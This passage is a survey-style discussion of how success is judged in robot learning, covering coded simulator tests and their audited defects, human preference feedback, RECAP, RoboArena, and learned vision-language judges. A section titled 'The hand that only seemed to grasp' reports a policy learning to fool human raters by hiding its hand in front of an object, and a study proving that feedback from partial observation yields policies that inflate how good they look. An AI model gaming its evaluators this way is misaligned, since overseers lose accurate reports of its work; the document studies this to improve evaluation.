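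By November 2026, models were also writing tests for goals a robot had not yet tried to reach. In *VerifLM* (2026), an image model edits a picture of the scene to show the desired result, and GPT-5.6 writes a program to check the corresponding object positions. The nine tasks include hanging, inserting, pouring and stacking.

### Training robots on the simulator's verdict

A coded test can be the entire reward. The 2025 method SimpleVLA-RL applies GRPO to a policy that turns images and instructions into movements, and rewards the policy only when it passes the simulator's success test. Wan and colleagues report that a policy starting from a single demonstration per task reached near-perfect performance. The demonstration probably matters, because a policy that always fails a yes-or-no test would never improve under GRPO.

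In *CaP-X* (2026), the policy is a language model with 7 billion parameters that writes short programs from ready-made functions for perception and movement. It trained with GRPO on three simulated tasks (lifting a cube, stacking cubes and wiping up a spill), for 50 rounds each. On a real arm, it then lifted the cube in 84 percent of trials and stacked cubes in 76 percent. During training, the programs had access to exact object positions. With camera-based perception, the reward might have penalized a correct program for a perception error.

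The simulator's success check doesn't depend on a learned model, so it is also a useful comparison for learned judges. CriticHack, a study of reward hacking, uses simulator completion as its control reward.

### Vedder's argument for simulators rebuilt from the real world

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Kyle Vedder makes the strongest claim for simulation as the future of robot training. The essay compares robots with language models. Labs first trained language models to imitate huge amounts of web text, then paid people to write better examples, and since about 2024 have relied heavily on reinforcement learning.

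Vedder thinks this last step, reinforcement learning, corrected faults that imitation had caused. A model that learns by predicting the next word does better on average with a confident guess than with an admission of doubt. It also learns only from observation, so it gets little practice at noticing and correcting its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning scores the final answer, so a model that can't recover from an early error scores badly.

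On this account, robot learning is still in the imitation stages and has far less data than the web provided for text. Companies improve their policies by having people take over when the robot goes wrong and adding the corrections to the training data. Vedder thinks doing this for every new task is unworkable. He expects laboratories to rebuild real scenes in traditional simulators, train policies there by reinforcement learning, and transfer them back to real robots.

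If Vedder is right, coded tests become much more important, because most training would take place where exact positions are available. But Vedder's examples of successful reinforcement learning in language models are mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. A simulated kitchen provides the position of the cup, but someone still has to write down where the cup should be and what else must not happen.

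Rebuilding scenes has become much easier. Zhang Jiaxin (2026) reported in China's *Science and Technology Daily* on a Berkeley team that gave OpenAI's Astra model a video of a real robot wiping ink off a metal rod with a sponge. In less than an hour, the model built a simulation that reproduced the wiping, including how the sponge deformed. AI agents then wrote a control program and improved it in the simulation, and the program worked on the real robot. In one test, the robot knocked the rod over because it had misjudged the weight. The team gave the AI a video of this failure, and it corrected both the simulation and the program. Because the robot's skill came from a written program, the case supports Vedder's point about rebuilding scenes more than the one about reinforcement learning. World Labs is also investing in this approach. Its *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) announced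 that SceniX, which turns real robots and scenes into simulations for training and testing, had joined the company in July.

Transfer back to the real world is less certain. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, points out that the company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation and transferred the result without changes, but that the strategy works less well for many other tasks. Small differences can cause failure. Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, tested a simulator-trained policy on a table 6 mm higher than expected. With a rigid gripper, it lifted the object in 36.7 percent of trials. A flexible gripper raised this to 63.3 percent with no further training. Even if a coded test judges every simulated attempt correctly, its results can therefore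 provide little evidence of how the policy will do on a real table.

### Incomplete tests and how to repair them

Critics object that a written test requires knowing the positions of the objects and requires its author to foresee everything that matters, and that both requirements are hard to meet outside a simulator.

To check object positions, researchers can combine written conditions with a learned model that looks at the scene. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) takes the conditions before and after each action from a formal description and has a vision-language model check them one at a time, with questions such as "Is the robot holding the cup?" In five simulated household tasks, this worked better than asking whether the action had succeeded. People can inspect the list of conditions, although each answer can still be wrong. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding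 agents write the success checks and reset procedures for real robots, then revise them after people assess how well they work. People make this assessment once for each task, and the robots then practise on their own.

Foresight is the harder problem, even in simulators. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, cite an analysis of failed attempts by OpenRUA, a system that controls robots through programs. In about a quarter of them, the success test included a condition missing from the instruction or contradicted it. Song and colleagues found 61 defects in 49 of the 142 tasks they audited:

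| Cause (November 2026) | Defects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | 17 | A bottle that the robot should shake passes once it is 3 cm off the table |
| Indirect measurement | 16 | The test reads the command to open the gripper instead of the position of the fingers |
| Unstated requirement | 15 | The robot picks up two bottles as told, but fails because they are not at the centre of the table |
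| Loose geometry | 10 | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside it |
| Verdict too early | 3 | A stack of blocks passes while it is toppling |

Forty of the defects let failures pass and 21 rejected successes. People had checked many of these tests against expert demonstrations, but an expert who completes the task properly never reaches the states where the test gives the wrong result.

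Written tests are defensible because people can find and fix such errors, and the audit is good evidence that they can. A language model first wrote down what the instruction required, then separately what the code accepted. It proposed up to four situations per task where the two might differ, built them in the simulator and ran the original test. A vision-language model that had not read the code then examined pictures of each case. Two people checked all 61 reported defects and confirmed every one. For each task, the audit cost $0.78 and took 18 minutes.

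Song and colleagues then repaired the code. The new tests measure whether the fingers still press on the object and require success to last for one second. They accept all 1,233 expert demonstrations in the check, and the 61 faulty cases remain as a permanent test for future versions. On RoboTwin 2.0, one of the three benchmarks, the repairs changed the verdict on 3.1 to 5.6 percent of attempts, depending on the policy, but did not change the ranking of the five policies. Scores on individual tasks changed much more. On the task of clicking a bell, the success rate of a policy called X-VLA fell from 95 to 20 percent, because it had often stopped just above the bell without touching it.

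A learned judge would be hard to repair this precisely, since it has no single line to correct and retraining can change its other verdicts. Still, the audit can't show how many defects remain. Reviewers found no real defects among 50 proposals that the vision-language model had rejected, but they couldn't count defects that nobody had proposed. The audit also relied on a learned judge and on people to decide when the code was wrong.

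To repair the tests, Song and colleagues also had to decide whether to keep conditions that the instruction didn't mention, and they removed them all. Under that rule, the line about the glass in the red-cup test would count as a defect, and the attempt that knocked the glass over would pass. Someone who wants the water to stay in the glass would say the test is defective without that line. Because the test is written out, the two sides can at least see which line they disagree about.

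## The case for keeping people as the judges

Whether the spilled glass counts as a failure depends on what the person who gave the instruction wanted, so one option is to ask that person. On this view, an automatic judge can only predict a human verdict, and when it disagrees with the person about what counts as success, the person is right. Wan and colleagues give this view some support. They consider human verdicts the labels closest to what the task is meant to achieve, and a person can judge any task without a new test.

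Nobody can watch every movement of a robot that practises for days, so most methods of this kind have people judge part of the robot's behaviour and train a model to extend those judgments to the rest. Unlike methods that use a general judge, these have people keep judging the particular robot while it learns.

### Choosing the better of two clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but can't easily define or demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. Three processes run at the same time:

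1. The policy acts, and a learning algorithm trains it to maximize the reward that a second network predicts.
2. A person watches two clips of the policy, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal, or says that they can't be compared.
3. The second network, the reward model, adjusts its predictions to fit all the choices so far.

To get from choices to rewards, the researchers assume that people are more likely to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the predicted totals for the two clips, the probability that a person prefers the first is

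$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which works much like chess ratings. With totals of 2 and 1, the probability that the person chooses the first clip is 0.73. Totals of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. Robometer uses the same loss for its comparisons. If the person chooses the second clip, training moves the two totals closer together or reverses their order.

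People also make mistakes, even when one clip is obviously better. The researchers therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10 percent of the time, which lowers the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.71. More importantly, that probability can never exceed 0.95, so one careless answer can't distort the rewards too much.

With 700 human comparisons per task, training on human preferences nearly matched training on the true reward across eight simulated robot tasks. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that its researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand, and that the resulting backflip was less elegant.

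The comparisons had to continue throughout training. When the researchers collected them only at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and policies that maximized it sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, one policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. This experiment used simulated comparisons based on the true score, so human error can't explain the result. It supports having people keep judging as the policy changes.

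### Drawing progress over a video

A comparison gives only one answer for two whole clips. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, had people draw a curve as they moved through a recording, raising or lowering it between 0 and 1 to mark how close the robot was to finishing. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way. For the red cup, the curve might rise as the gripper lifts it, drop when the cup falls, and enter a marked zone at the top once the cup stands on the plate.

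Different people agreed well on which moments of an attempt were better but not on the numbers. One person might put the lifted cup at 0.4 and another at 0.6. The reward model therefore learns mainly from the order of the frames. If a person draws frame $q$ more than 0.2 above frame $t$, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; r(t) - r(q) + 0.1\big)$$

where $r$ is the model's score. Scores of 0.50 for $t$ and 0.55 for $q$ are in the right order but too close together, so the loss is 0.05. A second loss teaches the model which frames count as success.

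For a task of stacking a green object on a red one, people sketched 1,201 attempts, and the reward model then scored about 38,000 recordings. A policy trained only on these recordings stacked the objects in 60 percent of trials under normal conditions, with ten starting positions. The early reward models gave high scores to unwanted behaviour, errors that Cabi and colleagues call "delusions". People sketched the attempts in which this happened, and the researchers retrained the reward model and the policy. This usually took two or three rounds.

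Sketching works only if a person can tell which of two moments is closer to the goal. The researchers don't expect it to suit repetitive movements, such as walking, or tasks where speed matters.

### Taking over the controls

A person watching the robot can also step in. In Luo, Xu and colleagues' *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an operator uses a 3D mouse to take control when the robot gets stuck or is about to do something it can't undo. The decision to take over is itself a judgment, and the correction gives the robot an example of what to do instead. The operator takes over often at first and less as the policy improves.

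The system, HIL-SERL, learned to insert computer parts, assemble a shelf and fit a timing belt. It reached 100 percent success on every task in the comparison, while imitation learning on a similar amount of human data averaged about 50 percent. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt took 6.

The reward, however, comes from a small network rather than the operator. For each task, people first steer the robot to produce about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. The network learns from these to recognise success in camera images, and it then assesses the robot throughout training. It is usually more than 95 percent accurate, but it checks many images in each attempt, so even rare mistakes can matter. Luo and colleagues sometimes collected further examples to correct them. HIL-SERL is therefore good evidence for the value of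 human corrections, but it judges success automatically, using a network that is trained for a single task and that people can retrain in minutes.

Constant supervision takes up a lot of an operator's time. In some other systems, the robot requests help instead. Wan and colleagues describe ThriftyDAgger, which hands control to the operator when the situation is unfamiliar or failure seems likely, within a limit on how often it may do so. This saves effort, but the robot won't request help with a mistake it doesn't detect.

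### RECAP: one human verdict per attempt

The company Physical Intelligence has used human verdicts on much longer tasks. For *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), it trained a large general policy to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes with a method called RECAP. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and on some attempts an operator also steps in to correct the robot. The label determines the reward at each step:

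$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

$C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large number. In a successful attempt, the remaining rewards add up to minus the number of steps left, while in a failed attempt the total is far lower. A separate network, the value function, learns to predict this total from the camera images and the instruction.

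The value function can then score individual movements. Suppose it predicts −40 when the gripper reaches for the red cup and −20 ten steps later. The robot has taken 10 steps and come 20 steps closer to finishing, so the movement has an advantage of +10. If the robot instead drops the cup and the prediction falls to −60, the advantage is −10 − 60 + 40 = −30. The policy trains on both kinds of movement, each with a text label that is "positive" if the advantage exceeds a threshold and "negative" otherwise. When the policy runs on the robot, its input always includes the "positive" label.

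With a value function, a single yes-or-no judgment of the outcome can help identify a much earlier mistake. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that struggles to insert the portafilter (the handled coffee basket) into an espresso machine because it picked the portafilter up at the wrong angle. A good value function should predict trouble as soon as the robot grasps it.

RECAP more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour on espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. It also let people tighten the definition of success. In one experiment, a folded T-shirt counted only if the collar was centred and facing up, and nobody had to write a test for this. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without demonstrations of the correction or any takeovers, the policy met this standard 97 percent of the time.

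These results took a lot of work. For the boxes, each of two rounds used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with an operator ready to step in. Amin and colleagues say the system relies on people for labels, corrections and resetting the scene. They also treat every correction as "positive", although they note that the quality of even experts' corrections varies. Human raters also decided which attempts succeeded in the final tests, so a flaw that people tend to overlook could have gone unnoticed in both training and testing.

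The company still used human labels to train its next general policy, *π0.7* (Physical Intelligence, 2026), released in April. According to Wan and colleagues, people annotated the training data for quality and mistakes.

### RoboArena: people compare policies

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), whose recordings supplied RoboReward's natural failures, uses human verdicts to rank finished policies. An evaluator at one of seven universities asks a central server for two policies, and the server picks them at random without naming them. The evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction, and runs both policies from starting positions that are as similar as possible. They then score each attempt from 0 to 100, say which policy they preferred, and explain why.

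Evaluators can choose any scene and task, so the comparisons cover far more situations than a fixed test would. This complicates the ranking, because a win on a task that is easy for both policies means something different from a win on a hard one. The researchers added estimates of task difficulty to the Bradley-Terry model to account for this.

RoboArena collected 612 pairwise comparisons of seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, evaluators also ran and scored the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. The ranking from the comparisons agreed better with the ranking from all these attempts than a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy did. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The check somewhat favours RoboArena, because both rankings use the same tasks and evaluators, and the exhaustive one includes the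 attempts from the comparisons.

Evaluators often gave both policies the same score but still clearly preferred one, for instance because it moved more swiftly or confidently. A yes-or-no verdict would have lost this information. But it also means that a preference isn't purely a judgment of success, and a confident robot may get credit for its manner. (Tian and colleagues used these human scores to test the automatic judges that overlooked the lid hitting the bowl.)

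If each attempt took two minutes, including scene setup, 4,284 attempts would take about 143 hours. To share the work, evaluators earn one comparison of their own policy for each comparison they run for others. *RoboColosseum* (2026) also has people compare policies in pairs, but can direct trials to the pairs whose order is least certain. It notes that RoboArena used only one type of robot and makes it hard to vary one condition at a time.

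### The hand that only seemed to grasp

The best-known failure of human judgment in this field comes from the 2017 work on comparing clips. People watched video to judge a simulated robot hand's attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

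The people in this experiment knew what they wanted, but they were wrong about what had happened because the video didn't contain the information they needed. So the claim that a person's verdict is closest to the truth combines a claim about judging what matters with a claim about judging what happened. A person has special authority on whether a spilled glass matters, but none on whether a hand is holding an object it hides from view. On that question, a person with one video is in much the same position as a vision-language model with the same video.

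Training makes the problem worse because it rewards the policy whenever the illusion works. An accidental illusion might mislead a person once, but here the policy learned to produce it. This can happen even if the policy has no concept of deception.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed mathematically what happens when a policy is trained on feedback from people who observe only part of what it does. They proved that, under certain conditions, the policy is guaranteed to make its performance look better than it is, put effort into making a good impression, or both. A robot might do the first by hiding a spilled glass behind a plate, and the second by holding a cup up to the camera before putting it down. If the designers know what the evaluator can't observe, they can sometimes correct for it and recover what the person wanted. In other realistic cases,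 the feedback fits several different goals, and more of it wouldn't settle which is right.

Supporters of human judgment reply that more cameras make this kind of illusion harder to produce. In the *FailBench* attempt where grapes seemed to be between the gripper's jaws, two other views showed them on the table. A person can also examine the result directly. RoboArena's evaluators set up the scene themselves and can walk over to the table. After HIL-SERL had assembled the motherboard, the researchers switched on the computer to check that it worked. Slower review should help too, since people gave most of the 2017 verdicts within seconds.

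These measures are sensible, but they make human feedback less practical. If checking an attempt takes a minute instead of four seconds, 900 verdicts take 15 hours instead of one. Even a careful inspector would miss some faults, such as a connector that works today but is slightly loose.

### A trade-off between convenient and trustworthy verdicts

Wan and colleagues think this conflict between availability and credibility applies to every kind of judge. Availability is how few resources a verdict takes, how early it arrives and how often one can ask for it. Credibility is how much one can learn about the task from a high score. Across the judges in their survey, they find that credibility falls as availability rises.

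Ways of judging a robot's success range from people to signals that a policy already produces, such as how certain it is about its next movement, with learned judges in between. The policy's signals take almost no extra work to collect and are available at every moment, but they measure how familiar a situation is to the policy, so a familiar kind of failure can score well. Many learned judges are trained on human verdicts.

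Some evidence from robot training supports the survey. In the *RoboReward* experiment, policies trained on a person's verdicts succeeded somewhat more often than those trained on the learned judge's grades. The grasping illusion is also consistent with the survey, because the verdicts that failed there were made quickly from short clips.

But the survey doesn't measure the trade-off. Wan and colleagues compare published systems by description, without a common scale for credibility or an experiment in which all four kinds of judge assess the same attempts. They acknowledge that every accuracy figure they collected comes from attempts not optimized against the judge, and that researchers have hardly studied how well robot judges perform when attempts are. Coded tests also fit the trade-off poorly, because running them in a simulator takes almost no resources, and a correct test proves more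 about the final state than a person watching a video could.

How accurately people judge these tasks is also uncertain. Wan and colleagues note that researchers rarely report how often the people who supply the reference labels are wrong. In Du and colleagues' simulated house, human raters scored only about 88 percent. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting how often two annotators agree, which would reveal ambiguous tasks and careless labels but not an illusion that misleads both annotators in the same way.

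## Whether instructions and examples can convey what counts as success

Two careful annotators can agree on everything a recording shows and still give different verdicts, because the instruction leaves open what counts as success. This is part of a problem researchers call reward specification, which is choosing a reward that is highest when the outcome is what people want. An automatic judge usually has only a sentence and a video, sometimes with a few worked examples. It can be accurate only if these contain enough information about what the person wanted and the judge uses that information.

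### What a short instruction leaves out

The instruction "Put the red cup on the plate" gives an object and a destination, but it doesn't specify which plate to use if there are two, whether the robot should first take a dirty spoon off the plate, whether the cup has to stay on the plate, what may happen to a nearby glass of water, or how gently the robot has to set the cup down.

People who design tests have to fill such gaps themselves. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) specifies each task by its starting conditions, its goal and constraints on how the robot reaches that goal. In one task, the robot has to lift a piece of jelly, return it and let go without damaging it at any point. *ManipScope* (2026) also considers the requested object and any required order of actions, and warns that one correct choice doesn't show that a robot followed the instruction. A robot told to pick the red cup from a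 pair will be right about half the time even if it ignores colour.

The verdict can depend heavily on whether a result has to last. Liang and colleagues scored the attempts in RRM-Bench-1K, their collection of real-robot videos, in two ways. One score counted every action the robot completed, while the other excluded actions whose results the robot later undid. The two final scores differed in more than a third of the attempts.

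To rule out side effects, someone has to decide how much disturbance is too much. Li, Eret and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPRO*, a set of 80 simulated tasks in homes and offices, report a stricter success rate alongside the usual one. If $G$ is 1 when the robot reaches the goal and $C$ is 1 when it causes a harmful contact, the stricter rate is the average of

$$G\,(1-C)$$

A contact counts as harmful if an object other than the target moves by more than 1 cm or turns by more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), or if the robot keeps pressing on furniture with more than 10 newtons of force. A robot can nudge a cup by 2 mm without failing. But the limits are the same for every object, so pushing a stapler 2 cm across an empty desk counts as harmful, while pushing a glass 9 mm to the edge of a table does not.

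Quality is even harder to write down. For RoboArena, Atreya and colleagues let each evaluator decide what made one attempt better than another. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), in which people compare videos of simulated attempts, reports that evaluators were more accurate when they had to explain their choice in writing. This may be because people can put part of their standard into words, or just because writing an explanation makes them pay attention.

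### Treating a stated goal as evidence

Since nobody can list every condition in advance, a robot or judge might try to infer the missing ones. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an imagined robot that has to reach a target and should prefer dirt paths to grass. Its designer tested it only on dirt and grass, so the reward doesn't cover lava. A robot that takes this reward literally will drive through lava if that route is shorter.

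They propose that the robot treat the stated reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. The key assumption is that designers tend to state rewards that lead to good behaviour in those situations. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features of the attempt, with weights $w$. The designer states the weights $\tilde w$, and $\tilde\phi$ describes the average features of the behaviour that these produce in the designer's own tests. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

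$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $P(w)$ is how plausible the weights were beforehand, and $\beta$ is high if the designer is good at choosing rewards. $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have stated, so that weights don't become more probable merely because they give all behaviour a high reward.

An invented version for the red cup has two features, whether the cup is on the plate and whether the glass has fallen over. The designer tested the robot on a table without a glass, and stated a reward of 1 for the cup and nothing for the glass. Three possible true rewards seemed equally plausible beforehand:

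| What the designer might really want | Value of the behaviour in the tests | Fast route, which knocks the glass over | Slow route around the glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cup counts 1, the glass doesn't matter | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The cup counts 1, a fallen glass costs 5 | 1 | −4 | 1 |
| The cup counts 1, a fallen glass earns 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

All three explain the designer's choice equally well because no glass could fall during the tests, so they remain equally probable. Both routes have an average value of 1, so a robot that maximized the average would take the fast one if it saved any time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the plan with the best worst case, which is the slow route.

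In simulated grid worlds, robots that reasoned this way avoided lava much more reliably than robots that took the reward literally, even when no feature identified lava and they had only raw measurements of the ground. Both kinds of robot did worse when the designer's reward depended on a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The others had a harder inference to make because they had to work from the classifier's output instead of the raw measurements.

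Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to ordinary conversation. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red infers that not all of them are, because the speaker would otherwise have said that all of them were. A judge could interpret an instruction the same way, by considering what the speaker had in view and what else they might have said.

A robot this cautious avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things such as an unexpected pot of gold, and the researchers expect that it will have to ask the designer follow-up questions. The true reward also has to be among the ones the robot considers. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, describes the true reward as something the designer knows implicitly. That may hold for lava, but a person who has never thought about how much spilled water matters may have to decide when a spill happens.

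Everyday instructions also fit the central assumption poorly. Suppose the glass had been on the table during the tests and the robot had knocked it over. The formula would then favour the conclusion that the designer didn't mind, since a designer who did mind would have stated a different reward. But people who talk to a household robot don't usually work out what a literal machine would do. They don't mention the glass because they expect any sensible helper to avoid it. A vision-language model has learned from a great deal of text about people and household objects, so it might interpret the omission better than the formula does.

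### Motion, placement and lasting results

A judge has to apply the stated conditions before inferring unstated ones. RRM-Bench-1K tests this with 1,117 videos of learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five types of real robot, so all the failures are natural. For each task, annotators wrote down the required objects, destinations, repetitions and order, and the rule for when each result keeps its credit. They then marked when the robot achieved, missed or lost each result, partly by checking events that a model had proposed. A program turned these marks into a score for every moment of the video.

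Liang and colleagues looked for attempts in which the usual signs of success are misleading, and grouped them into suites. Three of these concern what the judge gives credit for (a fourth deals with cameras that miss the outcome):

- The robot makes the right motion without the effect. It wipes with an empty gripper, for example, or presses a switch that doesn't flip.
- The robot handles an object well but chooses the wrong object, destination or order, or leaves one out.
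- The robot achieves a result and then loses it. In one video, it puts a book on a shelf and then sweeps the book and the shelf off the table.

The test pairs each such attempt with one that really earned the credit. A judge only has to rank the two correctly, so the researchers could test 27 judges that produce very different kinds of output.

The best judges rarely gave a failed attempt as high a final score as a typical completed one. For 34 failed attempts from the first two suites, the researchers counted how many received a final score at or above the judge's median for completed attempts at the same task. The count was one for Flora-Rewarder (a specialised judge with 27 billion parameters), two for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, three for Robometer and 19 for TOPReward.

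Final scores were also useful for choosing between attempts. In 28 tasks with attempts of varying success, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest score to the most complete attempt 85 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for a random choice. Of the tenth of all attempts that Robometer scored highest, every one was a full success, compared with 93 percent for RoboReward's top tenth and 47 percent for a random selection. This ranking apparently mixed attempts at different tasks, so a judge may have done better partly by recognising the easy tasks. Even so, a laboratory that wants to filter recordings could already use several of these judges.

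Scores during an attempt were much less reliable. The labels contain 1,702 moments when the robot lost progress, including 863 at the end of a failed try and 704 after a drop or a failed release. Only 54 followed placing an object at a wrong destination, 66 followed the loss of something already achieved, and 15 followed an action that had no effect.

A judge that reported setbacks at random would catch some of each kind, so the researchers compared how often a judge reported a setback after each kind with how often it reported setbacks overall. After a drop or failed release, every general-purpose model reported a setback 10 to 36 percentage points more often than it did overall, but after a wrong placement the difference was at most 4 points. These models detected at most 6 percent of wrong placements when they scored a whole video, and between 4 and 35 percent when they compared two neighbouring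 moments.

The difference makes sense, because a falling cup looks like a setback under any instruction, but a cup on the wrong plate looks like progress unless the judge checks the instruction. In one video, a robot releases a product into the wrong basket, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 raises its progress score to the maximum. The video came from a camera on the robot's wrist, which may have made the baskets harder to tell apart. Specialised judges did somewhat better, with Robometer reporting setbacks 19 points more often than usual after wrong placements, but none caught more than half of the wrong placements.

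Lost results were easier to detect. Robometer detected 55 percent of them, a newer version of Robo-Dopamine detected 68 percent, and RoboReward detected none. These figures are rough because all 66 cases come from seven attempts.

No judge reliably tracked every kind of setback. RoboReward's score stayed the same at 73 percent of the moments when the state of the task changed. Most other specialised judges instead reported false setbacks, and the median one did so at a quarter of the moments when the robot was making progress.

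### Whether examples of failure help

Examples might convey what an instruction doesn't. Tian and colleagues argue that judges are too generous because they have learned from too few real failures. To measure the problem, they compared three judges with human scores from RoboArena on 723 tasks, with two to six attempts each. The judges were GVL running on GPT-5, Robo-Dopamine, and ReWiND, which learns from successful demonstrations and synthetic negatives. For each pair of attempts that people had scored differently, they checked whether the judge ranked the two in the same order as people did, which random guessing would do half the time.

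The judges agreed with people on 72 to 77 percent of pairs for picking and placing. Agreement was in the low or middle 60s for turning objects over and pouring, and between 52 and 62 percent for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard.

The decline is worrying, but it probably has less to do with safety and quality than Tian and colleagues suggest. The rankings in this test come from RoboArena evaluators' scores, not their separate preferences, and the rule was to score the maximum progress an attempt made. If evaluators followed the rule, a robot that put the cup on the plate and then knocked over the glass could still score 100. The most striking example of an overlooked side effect, the lid that hit the bowl, came from the researchers' own robot. So the judges often disagreed with people even about how far a robot had got, and the test does not show how well they would judge side effects.

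The researchers calculated each judge's ranking by adding up its scores over all moments of each attempt, which may also have lowered agreement. Unless every recording has the same number of frames, a robot that hovers near the goal for a long time can get a higher total than one that finishes quickly.

Tian and colleagues then gave GVL examples of failure in its prompt, without any retraining. They tried three versions:

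1. Written descriptions of common failures at the task, which a language model had condensed from the evaluators' comments.
2. The same descriptions, with pictures from videos of real failures.
3. The descriptions and pictures, with a score for each moment of a failed attempt.

Nobody had scored the failures moment by moment, so the researchers used GVL to score a pair of attempts ten times. They kept a set of scores that ranked the two attempts in the same order as people had, and used the worse attempt's scores as the example.

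The written descriptions made little or no difference. Adding the videos improved accuracy by about 8 percent on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, where typical failures are easy to see. On pouring and tool use, the videos alone were not enough, but adding the moment-by-moment scores improved accuracy by about 10 percent. In one case, GVL needed a scored example before it lowered its scores at the moment a robot dropped a wiper.

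This is the most direct evidence that examples can convey something that words don't, at least to GPT-5. It is weaker evidence that failures in particular are what helps, because the researchers didn't try the same number of scored successes, and a single worked example had already helped GVL in the work that introduced it. The test also covered only 30 pouring tasks and 47 tool-use tasks, so an improvement of 10 percent there is uncertain. The researchers removed the attempt that supplied Robo-Dopamine's goal picture from the test, but they don't report removing the attempts used as failure examples. If those stayed in, GVL had already been given some of the answers.

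### Missing failures and the rival explanations

Tian and colleagues respond to several other reasons judges might be too generous. One is that a camera doesn't record forces, touch or sound, so the judge lacks the evidence it needs. They reply that people judge these attempts accurately without force or touch data. This reply is weaker than it seems because RoboArena's evaluators ran the robot themselves and could look at the table from any side, so their scores don't show how well a person would do with only the judge's video.

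A better reply is that missing evidence can't explain some of the mistakes. When a robot poured nuts from a red cup and some landed outside the plate, the spill was visible, yet GVL and ReWiND kept raising their scores. Missing evidence may still explain other mistakes, such as misjudging a weak grip.

Another proposal is to leave the training data as they are and have judges estimate their own uncertainty. Tian and colleagues answer that measuring how often a judge marks failures as successes requires failures to test it on. That seems right, but testing a judge may take far fewer failures than training one. Uncertainty estimates also have a use that more data can't replace. If the judge can't tell whether the person minds about the glass, it could ask them, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend.

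Critics of learned judges prefer to write the conditions as code or temporal logic. This would help with the lid, because the instruction said not to hit the bowl, although on a real table the system would still need a way to detect the contact. It would help less with unstated conditions, because people who write rules also leave conditions out. When Song and colleagues audited coded success tests, the most common defect was a missing condition. Tian and colleagues expect written rules and learned judges to complement each other.

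Another objection is that vision-language models have already learned from the many accidents and failures on the web. Tian and colleagues reply that few of those examples show robots or come with human scores. The results from RRM-Bench-1K fit this reply poorly. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model, gave undeserved credit to only 6 percent of the failed attempts in the first two suites, while VLAC-Cut, which did train on robot failures, gave it to 50 percent. The comparison shows that having failure data is not enough, but it doesn't show that such data are useless, because the two models differ in many other ways.

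Missing failure data is a plausible part of the explanation. Robometer's rankings improved when its training included failed attempts, which supports this. But the kind of failure probably matters as much as the number of failures. Training mostly on dropped objects would do little to help a judge recognize when an object has been put in the wrong place. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest labelling failures by cause and checking whether a judge gets better at detecting each cause without raising more false alarms.

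### Same meaning, different score

A judge that understands an instruction should give the same score when someone rewords the instruction without changing its meaning. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,390 recordings of real robots with 21,673 verified paraphrases, about nine per recording. Some paraphrases replace words, some rearrange the sentence, and others switch between describing the action and describing the goal. In a switch from action to goal, "place the red cup on the plate" might become "the red cup should be on the plate."

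Rewording could substantially change the progress score for the same video, and sometimes changed the verdict from failure to success or the reverse. The problem affected both commercial and open vision-language models, and it grew as the wording moved further from the original. Neither larger models nor written reasoning reliably reduced it. Judges trained specifically on labelled robot recordings were much more stable.

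This finding complicates all the earlier evidence about instructions. If wording alone can change the verdict, the results of a test with one wording per task depend partly on how each task happened to be phrased. Someone who adds a condition to correct a judge also can't be sure it worked, because some of the change in score may come from the new wording rather than the condition.

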